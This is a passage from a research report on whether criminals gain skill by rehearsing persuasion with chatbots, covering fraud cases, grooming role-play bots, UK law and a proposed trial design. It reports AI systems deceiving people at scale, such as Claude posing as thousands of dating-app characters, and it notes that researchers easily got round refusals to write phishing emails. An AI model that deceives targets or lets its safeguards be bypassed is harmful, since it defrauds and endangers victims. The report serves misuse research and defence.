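The study is small, and 10 of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The two partners recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, so some of the difference in compliance may reflect which app people wanted. The human partners did this as part of their ordinary jobs and, as Gressel and colleagues point out, lacked the months of experience that real fraudsters have.

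Still, of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing AI with people who had trained to win someone's trust. Six hours of training did not make the humans as effective as the AI. A better coach or more practice might have, but participants praised the AI for being constantly attentive and positive, which is hard for a tired person keeping up several conversations.

### Why practise at all?

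If AI already persuades better than trained humans in written conversation, a wrongdoer who works by text gains more by having it write to his targets than by practising on it. He skips the effort of learning, gets a better persuader than he would have become, and can hold many conversations at once. On this argument, rehearsal adds little to the danger even if it works, because anyone who could rehearse with an AI would use it to automate the persuasion instead.

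The argument holds even if the AI is no more persuasive than a person. In an invented example, a fraudster holds 20 conversations a day and succeeds in 1 out of 100, which is one success every five days. If practice doubles his success rate, he succeeds twice every five days. An automated system that holds 1,000 conversations a day at half his original success rate succeeds five times a day.

The number of conversations matters less when the wrongdoer wants something from a particular person, such as a colleague with access to company accounts. Then only the chance of success with that person counts, so it matters whether AI is more persuasive than a well-trained human. The evidence that it is seems fairly good for written arguments, where AI also beat elite debaters and professional canvassers. The evidence is weaker for deception, because the humans in those experiments were survey participants,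 university staff and a communications professional, and none of the studies tested an AI against experienced fraudsters.

Most of the models in these experiments are now old, so current ones may have a larger advantage. But Hackenburg and Tappin's team found that a tenfold increase in computing power added only 1.6 points. The team also doubts whether people would sit through long, fact-filled conversations with an AI outside a paid survey. That would limit automated persuasion, but it would also limit a person who learned to persuade in the same way.

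Automation and practice can also complement each other. People who had worked in romance-baiting operations told Gressel and colleagues that junior staff build trust and then hand victims over to senior specialists, who get the money. The insiders considered this last stage too important to automate. If AI takes over the earlier work and delivers more victims, fewer scammers will have a use for practice, but any skill a specialist gains from it will affect more people.

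### Where automation is weaker

The substitution argument fails when a person has to do the talking, or when using AI directly is too likely to fail or be detected.

**Services that refuse or detect misuse.** Most models in the 2024 phishing experiment refused explicit requests for phishing emails, but the researchers easily got round this. In the romance-baiting study, moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta flagged none of the trust-building conversations, since friendly messages look harmless. A wrongdoer might also avoid commercial services. In the 2025 persuasion study, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, but this required a second model trained on 56,283 conversations with records of how people's opinions had changed, which few fraudsters would have.

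Screening by the recipient's email service may be a greater obstacle. In the 2024 phishing study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was very good at spotting fraudulent emails and rarely flagged genuine ones, although the main test included only 18 genuine ones. Better screening could therefore push fraudsters towards conversations that software can't read, making practice more attractive to them.

A relative, coach or colleague already has the target's trust, which an AI talking to the same person as a stranger would have to earn. The university phishing test shows that an AI can exploit an existing relationship in writing by posing as someone the target knows, but the impersonation may fail if the target speaks to the real person. Someone abusing his own relationship with the target doesn't have that problem, and he usually has to keep up the deception in person. He could use AI to draft his messages,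 but otherwise he has only his own skill, which rehearsal might improve.

The case for substitution is weakest in face-to-face contact, because a chatbot can't knock on a door and a person can't easily read its suggestions unnoticed while talking to someone. None of these experiments tested persuasion in person, so they don't show whether the techniques that work for AI in writing would help a human face to face. Reciting dozens of facts, for instance, might put off a stranger on a doorstep. The SOPHIE trial came closer to testing this, since it assessed people on a video call with an actor, but it taught them to comfort patients rather than persuade them.

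**Live voice.** It is much less clear whether automation can replace a person on the telephone. Gressel and colleagues barred calls and voice notes, and DeepMind's study used only text. SOPHIE held spoken conversations, but its trainees knew they were talking to a simulation and had no reason to test it. A fraudulent caller has to answer a suspicious target's questions without an odd pause or a wrong tone, and may have to sound like someone the target knows.

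The text experiments can't show how far the voice systems available in late 2026 have narrowed this exception. To find out, researchers would need to have an AI and trained humans phone the same kinds of targets, who didn't know whether a human or an AI would call. If the AI did as well by phone as it does in writing, a fraudster would have as little reason to practise phone calls as to practise writing emails.

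## What is known about offenders' use of chatbots

The experiments on phishing emails and romance-baiting suggest that a fraudster who works by text gains more from having AI write to his targets than from practising on it. Most recorded cases fit this pattern. The reports come mainly from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies investigate and ban accounts that break their rules, and publish some of their findings.

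The table sorts six cases by how the offenders used AI. Its sources include Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The last case comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

| Case | Source | What the AI did | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean IT workers | Anthropic, 2025 | Held mock interviews, wrote answers, helped during coding tests | Rehearsal and live assistance |
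| Romance fraud service | Anthropic, 2025 | Wrote messages for users to send | Live assistance |
| Network of dating apps | Anthropic, 2026 | Played thousands of people, suggested replies to paid staff | Automation and live assistance |
| Covert recruitment in Syria | Anthropic, 2026 | Translated and advised during conversations | Live assistance |
| Fake dating agency in Cambodia | OpenAI, February 2026 | Answered staff's requests, ran a chatbot | Live assistance and automation |
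| Scam network in Cambodia | OpenAI, July 2026 | Wrote and translated messages | Live assistance |

Only the North Korean case clearly includes practice.

### Mock interviews under a false name

North Korean workers take remote technology jobs under false identities, and the FBI estimates that these schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programmes. In the activity that Anthropic traced, programming made up 90% of the workers' use of Claude and preparing for job interviews made up 10%. The preparation included mock interviews and coaching, so the workers were using Claude to practise for conversations with interviewers they meant to deceive.

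The case doesn't show that the practice worked. Anthropic did not separate the mock interviews from answers that Claude wrote for the workers, so practice may have been a small part of the 10%. The workers also had invented career histories and live help with coding tests, so any job they got could have been due to those rather than the practice.

Anthropic's main concern is that AI now replaces training. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could deploy. Anthropic concludes that AI has removed this limit, because the workers seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without Claude. If so, they had not acquired these skills themselves. However, the evidence comes from what the workers asked Claude to do. People seldom ask for help with things they find easy, so the requests may make the workers look less able than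 they were.

An honest applicant could have practised the same way. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting on the scheme and information from partners, so it could discover the mock interviews even if they did not look suspicious.

### Messages written to order

More than 10,000 people a month used a service on Telegram marketed to romance fraudsters. It offered replies from several AI models and advertised Claude as the emotionally intelligent one. According to Anthropic, the service let people write convincingly in languages they did not speak well. The number of users suggests a demand for ready-made messages, but it doesn't show how many users committed fraud or how many victims they had.

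Someone who sends AI-written messages all day might also learn from them, as people did from AI-revised cover letters. But nobody appears to have tested how well romance fraudsters write once they lose access to the AI.

The dating-app case was mostly automation. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 characters, who talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 500 per character.

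The studio also paid real people, about one for every three AI characters. These workers made the video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude could not do. When they texted, a smaller model suggested three replies and they picked one. The studio had therefore automated most of the writing and kept humans for live contact. The experiments leave the most doubt about whether AI can replace people in live contact. Practice might help with video calls, but Anthropic's account of the case doesn't mention anyone practising.

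In the Syrian case, an operator based in China tried to covertly recruit people as part of an operation against Uyghurs. Claude translated replies for the operator, who spoke no Arabic, and gave advice during the conversations. It refused several of the most serious requests, including one for covert interrogation, but it also played an expert who checked the deception for faults. This feedback may have improved only the plan, without teaching the operator anything.

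A weapons developer in China similarly told Claude to play a hostile reviewer of a proposal for an anti-torpedo system, and revised the text after each critique. So some people who misuse chatbots have already used them as a critical audience. Rehearsing a meeting would be only slightly different, but Anthropic's accounts of these two cases don't describe anyone doing that.

AI companies do not usually check whether offenders become more skilled by using chatbots. When Anthropic assesses how much AI helped a cyber operation, for example, it considers how far AI increased the operation's speed, scale and depth. All three could increase without the operator becoming more skilled.

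### Learning the work in a scam compound

The network in OpenAI's July report probably operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that public reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds, where criminal groups house workers and make them defraud people online. The network ran investment, romance and gambling frauds and impersonated the police. OpenAI's earlier case study *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and conversations with victims.

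The Poipet network also used ChatGPT to advertise jobs for "chatters", keep records of workers' debts and fines, and translate discussions about visas and discipline. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts, so some of the people sending the messages may themselves have been victims of trafficking.

OpenAI describes how the network recruited and punished workers but not how it trained them. To measure uplift, researchers would most need to know how well a recruit would learn without a chatbot. A new worker in a compound may have a script, experienced colleagues to copy and real targets to practise on. That would fit what former workers told Gressel and colleagues about junior staff and senior specialists.

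If that arrangement is typical, practising with a chatbot probably helps a compound worker less than it helps someone working alone. But a recruit who gets the script wrong loses the organisation a victim, so a manager might still prefer beginners to make their first mistakes with a chatbot. Supervisors could also pass on the AI's feedback, which is what worked best for the debt collectors.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the groups the company banned repeatedly added AI to their existing work rather than building new operations around it. A group that started using AI for practice would probably add it to its existing training, and the change might be hard to notice from outside because the group's frauds might look the same as before.

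### Chatbots that play children

The evidence on grooming shows much more about which chatbots are available than about why people use them. Child protection bodies and researchers have found many that play sexualised children, and some worry that users are rehearsing abuse.

The most widely cited count comes from *Character Flaws*, a March 2025 report by the online-analysis company Graphika. The company searched five websites where people create and share chatbot characters, and found more than 10,000 characters whose labels described sexualised minors or role-play involving them. Nearly all were on one site, Chub AI, where it found 7,140 labelled as sexualised girls and about 4,000 labelled as underage and able to take part in abuse scenarios. The other four sites had just over 100 between them.

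These figures depend on labels. Some creators disguise a character's age, which would make the count too low, and the two categories on Chub AI may overlap. The analysts did not test how the chatbots would respond. Some characters had tens of thousands of chats or more, and users' comments suggested that many were explicit. But one person can start many chats, and the number of chats doesn't show what users wanted from them.

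The Internet Watch Foundation runs a hotline for finding and removing images of child sexual abuse. Its *'Disturbing' AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025) reports 17 incidents of illegal AI-generated images on one site since June of that year. Hardy's *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* (2025) reports that analysts found characters on such a site that let users simulate sexual scenarios with children, some of them portrayed as seven-year-olds. The 17 incidents concern images and don't show how many people used the characters.

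*Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbots and violence against women and girls more broadly. In one test, the researchers asked ChatGPT about grooming as if they wanted to understand the subject, and it gave them detailed guidance. They acknowledge that search engines offer such information too, although a chatbot tailors it to the user's questions. The researchers used ChatGPT only to get guidance in this test and did not practise a conversation with it.

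The report also says that abusive role-play lets users "rehearse abuse". This is an inference from what the chatbots do, as the report includes no measurements of whether users became better at approaching children or went on to try. A search of more than 2,300 studies for the report found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Of these, six were about a single companion app, Replika, nine used data from 2023 or earlier, and five were peer-reviewed.

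People may use these characters for sexual gratification, out of curiosity or to win approval from others. Graphika found online communities that held character-creation competitions, and one creator who said he enjoyed getting "likes". None of these motives requires a plan to approach a real child. Some characters come closer to rehearsal, because their scenarios are about grooming and let the user play either the adult or the child. A person could also learn something from role-play without meaning to practise.

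### Skill and boldness

Simulated abuse could make someone more dangerous by improving their skill at winning a child's trust. It could also make them bolder or lead them to see abuse as normal, without improving that skill.

Most of these characters look like a poor way to gain skill. Their creators built them to take part in abuse, and some scenarios are set in fictional worlds where it is legal, so the user has no need to win anyone's trust. McGlynn and colleagues' study of the website Character.AI found that chatbots seemed to treat refusal or distress as part of the story and carried on. A real child might end the conversation or tell a parent. Like the fundraiser whose simulated donor always gives, someone who had practised with such a character would have no experience of a refusal that ends the conversation.

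Practice that improved grooming skills might contain nothing sexual, since much of grooming is gaining trust. Graphika's searches would not have found such practice, and a company reading the conversations might see only an adult chatting to a fictional teenager. The most visible role-play may therefore teach little while more useful practice goes unnoticed, though there is no direct evidence that such practice is happening.

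A chatbot could make an offender bolder even if it simulates a child unrealistically. A character that always goes along with abuse could lead someone to expect less resistance from a real child, or to believe that children welcome abuse. An unrealistic character might even be more dangerous in this respect than a realistic one, which would show fear and distress.

The CARE trial supports this only indirectly. Some novices became more confident in their listening as their empathy fell, but that confidence is very different from willingness to abuse a child.

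Most evidence about abuse itself concerns images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) states that AI-generated abuse material feeds people's sexual interest in children, makes extreme violence seem normal and makes people more likely to abuse a child in person. Conversing with a simulated child is more active than viewing images, which might strengthen these effects, but the obvious fiction of some scenarios might weaken them.

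Chitham and Downing (2026), in *How is AI changing the scale and scope of online enticement?*, suggest that chatbots could embolden people to approach real children. They cite a study in which 42% of respondents had initiated contact with children after viewing abuse images. The order of events doesn't show that the images caused the contact, because people who want to contact children may also be more likely to seek out such images. Chitham and Downing present the comparison with chatbots as an open question.

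Other users, as well as chatbots, may make abuse seem more normal. Graphika found that contributors to a technology board on the anonymous forum 4chan showed little concern about sexualised child characters, while some people in similar communities on Reddit thought such characters went too far. Spending time among people who treat abuse as entertainment might change someone's views even if they rarely used a chatbot. Any study of the chatbots' effect would have to separate it from the influence of other users.

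### Could simulation prevent abuse?

One hypothesis is that some people who can act out a fantasy with a simulated child might have less reason to look for a real victim. If so, taking the software away could increase the danger to children.

No published study appears to have followed users of these chatbots to see whether they later offended more or less. The claim that simulation substitutes for offending and the claim that it emboldens people therefore both rest on plausible accounts of motives. The studies of images bear more directly on the second claim, but it is also hard to tell cause from effect in them.

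Both claims could be true of different people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 users would abuse a child if the chatbots did not exist. If the chatbots divert 5 of them but embolden 8 others to offend, 23 users will offend, a net increase of 3 even though the chatbots protect some children. This increase would be hard to detect because people who already have a sexual interest in children are probably more likely to use the chatbots. Users could therefore offend at a higher rate than other people even if the chatbots reduced offending.

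Criminal cases are especially bad evidence on this question. When police find simulated abuse on an offender's computer, they learn that the chatbot did not prevent that crime, but someone whom a chatbot kept from offending would not appear in the records. Users who say that role-play keeps them from offending aren't a reliable source either, since they have an interest in keeping access to it.

Even if such products did substitute for abuse, some would still cause harm. The IWF points out that people can train image generators on photographs of real abuse, which harms the survivors again. A text-only character doesn't raise that problem in the same form.

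The argument also doesn't obviously apply to fraud. Role-play might satisfy a sexual desire, but practising a swindle doesn't give a fraudster the money he wants.

### What UK law covers

British law deals more clearly with AI-generated abuse images than with chatbot conversations. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The official online text lists the offence as not yet in force. It covers programs and online services, but only those designed to produce images, so a text-only chatbot would fall outside it.

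Older laws might cover text. According to an account by McGlynn and colleagues, current to 9 March 2026, someone who shares a character designed for simulated child abuse could be guilty of publishing obscene material. Someone who only talks to one could be guilty of sending obscene messages over a public network, even if nobody receives them. The researchers think prosecutions are unlikely, partly because few people realise the laws might apply. A person practising how to gain trust could commit neither offence, because the messages need not be obscene.

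Possessing written advice on how to abuse children sexually is also an offence. The 2026 Act extends this law on "paedophile manuals" to AI-generated images, as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains. A saved conversation in which a chatbot coached someone in grooming might count as such advice, but a court would have to decide.

The Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on companies, but it has a gap where people are most likely to practise. It covers services on which users share characters, such as the sites Graphika studied. But according to Osborne Clarke, it doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to the user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and doesn't generate pornography. McGlynn and colleagues add that the Act's duties on pornography exclude text-only material.

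The 2026 Act lets ministers narrow this gap. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* explains that ministers can make regulations about illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or facilitate certain serious crimes. The second power could matter for rehearsal, since a practice conversation might help someone commit a crime without containing any illegal material.

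Two law firms' accounts of the final Act, Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, list a new offence of supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. Two other firms, Osborne Clarke and Stephenson Harwood, mention only the ministers' power. The House of Lords had voted for such an offence on 18 March, but RPC expected the government to oppose it in the Commons (*Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*).

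Uplift matters in only some of these legal questions. If a company intentionally helps someone commit a crime, prosecutors don't have to prove that the person would have failed without its help. They do have to prove the intention, which is difficult, especially for a general-purpose chatbot. In a negligence claim, a court would ask whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot, so a victim would need much the same evidence as a researcher measuring uplift, but about a single case.

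### Why few recorded cases is weak evidence

The shortage of recorded rehearsal might mean that offenders rarely practise with chatbots. It might also mean that nobody notices when they do.

Investigations often begin with a lead from outside the company. OpenAI started looking into the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp, and an independent researcher led Anthropic to the romance fraud service. Private practice is less likely to produce such a lead, because it has no victim to complain and needs no advertising. If a fraudster later phones someone who reports him, the victim can describe the call but can't know whether he rehearsed it. Similarly, Chitham and Downing point out that children may not recognise when a groomer is using live assistance.

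The conversations may look innocent. Even in the dating-app case, where Claude was talking to the victims, its instructions resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the fraud. A practice conversation with an imaginary person would contain even less evidence of wrongdoing.

Many conversations also go unread. An employee of one technology company told McGlynn and colleagues that the company scanned users' conversations with its chatbot for images of child abuse but did not search them for other violations. Graphika found that users could download many of the sexualised child characters and run them on their own computers, where no company can see them. Some offenders use several companies' models, so an investigator at one company may see only the messages while the practice takes place on another company's model.

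Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic selected the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable and new, and acknowledges that they aren't typical misuse. A company might leave out a fraudster who practised phone calls for an hour if it could report a network of 4,700 false identities instead.

Even if a company has published no cases of offenders rehearsing on its chatbot, that is only weak evidence that none do. Suppose, for illustration, that the company discovers and publishes 2% of such cases, and that each discovery is independent. If 20 offenders rehearse, there is a 67% chance that the company will publish no cases. If 100 do, the chance is still 13%. If the company discovers and publishes only 0.2% of cases, the chance is 37% even with 500 offenders.

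The reports still make it less likely that practice was widespread among the banned fraud networks. Once investigators have identified a criminal network, they can read its other conversations, and Anthropic published the mock interviews when it found them. If the networks had routinely practised on the same accounts, the companies would probably have noticed. But the reports are little guide to what people do alone on models that nobody monitors.

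Seized phones and computers could reveal more, because police can search them after a crime without relying on the chatbot company. But police would have to look for practice conversations, which may contain nothing illegal, and would find them only if the offender had kept them.

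## How a study of rehearsal uplift could be designed

Police files and company reports can't show how well an offender would have done without a chatbot. A randomised trial could show this for ordinary skills, with volunteers standing in for offenders. Researchers have already used most parts of such a trial in separate studies, but nobody appears to have combined them.

Novices would prepare in different ways before asking strangers for something harmless. They would make the request without help, and the researchers would count how often the strangers agreed.

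### The groups to compare

Researchers would recruit adults with no experience of sales, fundraising or counselling and randomly assign them to one of six groups. A seventh group would have no human persuader.

| Group | Before the test | During the test |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | Unrelated task | Unaided |
| Ordinary materials | Guides and recorded examples | Unaided |
| Human partner | Practice with another volunteer, who can comment | Unaided |
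| AI practice alone | Practice with a simulated partner | Unaided |
| AI practice with feedback | The same, plus comments from an AI coach | Unaided |
| Live assistance | Unrelated task | AI suggests replies |
| Automation | Nothing | AI holds the conversation |

The main group of interest practises with AI and gets feedback. Comparing it with a group that does no practice shows whether the training works at all. Comparing it with groups that use ordinary materials or practise with a human partner measures uplift, and comparing it with a group that practises with AI but gets no feedback shows how much the feedback adds.

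All participants should prepare for the same length of time, and the alternatives to chatbot practice should be good ones. In the Lend an Ear trial, a minute and a half of video had more than half the effect of the AI coach, so comparing a chatbot with a dull leaflet would exaggerate its uplift. Human practice partners should be free to give feedback, as a friend would. If only the AI gave feedback, the trial couldn't separate the benefit of AI from the benefit of feedback.

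The live assistance and automation groups show whether practising is worth an offender's time. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the AI often did better still alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish separate scores for people alone, AI alone and people with AI. A study of rehearsal needs a fourth score, for people who have practised with AI and no longer have it.

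As in the trials with students and logic puzzles, scores earned with AI can't stand in for scores earned without it. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues found the same with management consultants in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. The consultants outscored a control group by 17 to 49 percentage points on data-science tasks while they had ChatGPT, but showed no sign of an advantage on technical questions without it.

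### Keeping the groups apart

People in the comparison groups will have chatbots on their phones. The best model for dealing with this is a 2025 trial of laboratory skills by Active Site, a non-profit that tests how AI affects biology. In the trial, 153 novices worked in supervised four-hour sessions for eight weeks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Half could use AI and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The researchers supplied everyone's laptops and phones. On the control group's devices, they blocked email, messaging and all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Only 4 of the 76 people in that group later reported using AI to study, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

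Rehearsal would be harder to supervise, because much of a chatbot's appeal is that people can practise at home every evening. Supervised sessions keep the groups separate but make the practice shorter and less natural. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had worked on uplift studies and found the same trade-off across the field. One suggestion from the interviews is an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. The researchers can then check whether excluding them changes the result. (The main analysis should still include everyone, because the people who cheat may differ from those who don't.)

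The chatbot can also change partway through a study. One interviewee noticed that a model had started refusing more requests, although its name had stayed the same. In a rehearsal trial, a simulated customer that became more agreeable in the third week would give late recruits different training from early ones. Researchers can prevent this by using a fixed version of the model, but that version may be out of date by the time they publish. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted four launches of leading models during the Active Site trial.

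Persuaders will know how they prepared, so those who practised with AI may do better partly because they expect to. Researchers can't remove this effect, but they can ask all the persuaders before the test how well they expect to do.

### The test

Each persuader would talk to 20 new targets within a day or two of the last practice session, and to another 20 about six weeks later. The targets would be adults who had agreed to take part in a study of influence. They would know that they might be talking to a person or an AI, and that it might try to mislead them. They would not know which one they were talking to, or how a human persuader had prepared. Hackenburg and colleagues ran nearly 19,000 conversations, which shows that blinding on this scale is practical.

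The request should differ from the practised ones, for instance by involving a new charity, so that nobody can do well just by remembering facts. Some of the conversations should be by phone or video, where it is less clear that automation can replace a person. Paying persuaders for each success would bring their motives closer to a fraudster's, but it would also reward lying, so the researchers would have to record what persuaders said as well as whether they succeeded.

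By the second round, some participants will have kept practising at home. The researchers can't prevent this for six weeks, but they should ask about it, since a tool that people keep using may do more good or harm than a better one they stop using.

### Outcomes that harm nobody

The simplest outcome to measure is a donation of real money, as in the experiment with professional canvassers. But targets lose little by agreeing, and a persuader can succeed without deceiving anyone.

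Researchers would also have to check persuaders' claims themselves, because they can't rely on targets to notice lies. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly targets felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

Bargaining with private information adds a motive to deceive. Suppose the persuader is selling an imaginary car and knows it needs a £400 repair. The researchers pay the buyer the car's true value minus the agreed price. They know the truth about the car, so they can count false statements and see whether practice increases what sellers earn by making them. However, people who are haggling are on their guard because they expect the other side to hold something back. The bargaining also ends in minutes, so it can't test whether someone can keep another person's trust for weeks.

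A deception game separates skill at misleading people from skill at convincing them. The persuader knows which of two options pays the target more, and the researchers randomly choose whether to reward the persuader for steering the target towards the better option or the worse one. If practice raises success by 5 percentage points in both cases, it has taught persuasion in general. A larger rise for bad advice would suggest that people had become better at deceit in particular, but detecting a difference between the two gains requires about four times as many conversations as detecting a gain of the same size. Because the rules allow lying, the game also can't show whether people who deceive well in it would be willing to do so in real life.

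Authorised workplace security tests come closest to real social engineering. Many organisations already send their own staff fake phishing emails. With an employer's permission, vetted persuaders could phone staff who had agreed to receive test calls over the next few months and ask them for a dummy code. This is the only outcome measure here in which targets would not be expecting a test at that moment. But they would be protecting their employer's property instead of their own savings, and the result might depend on how well that employer trains its staff.

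#### Grooming

No ethical trial could measure grooming directly, because researchers can't let people rehearse it with a simulated child or test it on a real one. They could instead measure neutral skills that grooming shares with ordinary friendship, such as getting an adult stranger to keep up a conversation for two weeks or to confide something harmless.

The results would be hard to apply to grooming. Children have less experience than adults, so an approach that adults see through might work on them. But an offender's success also depends on access to a child and on whether other adults are paying attention, and practice with a chatbot changes neither. The trial also would not measure any effect of role-play on willingness to offend. If practice did not improve the neutral skills, that would be a reason to worry less about chatbots coaching groomers, but not about chatbots emboldening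 people.

### How many conversations it would take

Suppose that 20% of targets agree to a request from someone who has not practised, and that the researchers want to detect a rise to 25%. They also want 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result if the rise is real. The number of conversations needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

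The 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 to 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary in the two groups, and the 0.05 in the denominator is the rise of 5 percentage points. Because the rise is squared, halving it nearly quadruples the number of conversations needed.

The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but those with the same persuader are not, because some persuaders are better than others. The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in the outcome that comes from differences between persuaders. If it is 0.02 and each persuader has 20 conversations, the number of conversations must be multiplied by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.02, or 1.38. That makes about 1,500 conversations, or 75 persuaders, in each group.

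With an average success rate of 20%, even a correlation of 0.02 means that persuaders' true rates have a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a smaller standard deviation, 0.7 points, which implies a correlation below 0.02 unless the standard deviation of targets' ratings was less than about 5 points. Novices may differ more, especially if some learn much faster than others, so 0.02 is a reasonable figure for planning.

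Giving each persuader more conversations reduces the number of persuaders needed, but by less and less.

| Conversations per persuader | Persuaders per group | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 129 | 1,290 |
| 20 | 75 | 1,500 |
| 40 | 49 | 1,940 |
| 100 | 33 | 3,250 |

The first round of testing needs 450 people across the six groups with human persuaders. Each person would hold 20 conversations, for a total of 9,000. The automation group adds roughly 1,090 conversations. Some people will drop out. In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. At that rate, the study would need to recruit about 90 persuaders per group.

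This is large but not unrealistic. If conversations last 14 minutes and everyone earns £12 an hour, as targets and ordinary persuaders did in the debate experiments, pay for the first round would be a little over £50,000. That excludes the practice sessions, the second round and staff. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and METR regards skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money.

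The comparison with a human partner needs the largest sample. If 25% of targets agree after a persuader has practised with a friend and 27% after practice with a chatbot, detecting the difference would take about 10,400 conversations per group, or 520 persuaders. A trial with 75 persuaders per group could therefore show that practice works but provide little evidence on whether a chatbot is slightly better than a friend.

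A cautious researcher would want more than 75 persuaders per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims, because early false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Meeting that threshold would take about 128 persuaders per group. The paper also cites evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the original size.

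### Lessons from biology

Uplift trials are most advanced in biology, where companies and governments want to know whether AI could help novices make a weapon. Their results suggest several pitfalls for a trial of rehearsal.

A study could start by finding out the base rate, which is how often targets agree when the persuader has not practised. Hong and colleagues' main outcome was whether novices completed three laboratory tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only 5 of the 76 people without AI and 4 of the 77 with it succeeded. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A persuasion trial could fail in the same way. If 5% of targets rather than 20% agreed without practice, detecting the same proportional rise would take about 5,330 conversations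 per group, before allowing for differences between persuaders.

Expert opinion cannot replace a pilot. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results came out. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Such predictions are still worth collecting, because comparing them with the result shows whether it should change anyone's mind.

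Measuring partial progress can reveal an effect that researchers would miss if they measured only final success. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Persuasion researchers could record whether a target kept talking or asked for details. But people who trained on child avatars asked better questions without clearly learning more of the truth, so researchers would still need to measure the final outcome.

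Results on a screen may not carry over to the physical world. Zhang and colleagues found that AI made novices four times as accurate at biology problems on a computer, while Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit in a laboratory. The two studies used different tasks, and Zhang and colleagues assigned some participants to conditions by alternation instead of at random, but both studies tested models from around mid-2025. The contrast is a reason not to judge rehearsal by how well people do against another chatbot.

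Researchers should also keep a complete record of the practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the Active Site participants' notebooks and chats. In one task, 56 people with AI seemed to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that they lacked manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Bad advice from the AI may therefore explain part of the low success rate, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If a rehearsal trial found no effect, its records could similarly show whether the coach gave poor advice or learners ignored good advice. A better model is likely to fix only the first problem.

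Many uplift trials are too small to give a clear answer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory trials with 8 and 10 participants, and the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether a new model helped novices plan a biological weapon more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The difference was not significant, and one participant's result was an outlier. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. Low scores in both groups might support that conclusion, but the lack of a significant difference does not, because the two models could be equally helpful.

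The choice of Kimi K3 for comparison also affects how much uplift the study finds. If every company compared its chatbot only with a rival's, each could truthfully report almost no uplift even if all the chatbots made people better at deception. Comparing AI practice with manuals and human partners avoids this problem.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, based on a pilot, that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, and that statistical power and formal tests make little sense for them. Such description would help here, but small changes in a success rate can matter a great deal when offenders approach many people, and watching a few participants closely can't reveal a change from 20% to 25%.

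### From a gain in skill to harm

A trial of this kind measures only one part of the danger. The number of victims in a year is roughly

offenders × targets each × success rate

The figures in the table are invented to show how the parts combine.

| | Offenders | Targets each | Success rate | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 200 | 1% | 2,000 |
| Practice raises success by a quarter | 1,000 | 200 | 1.25% | 2,500 |
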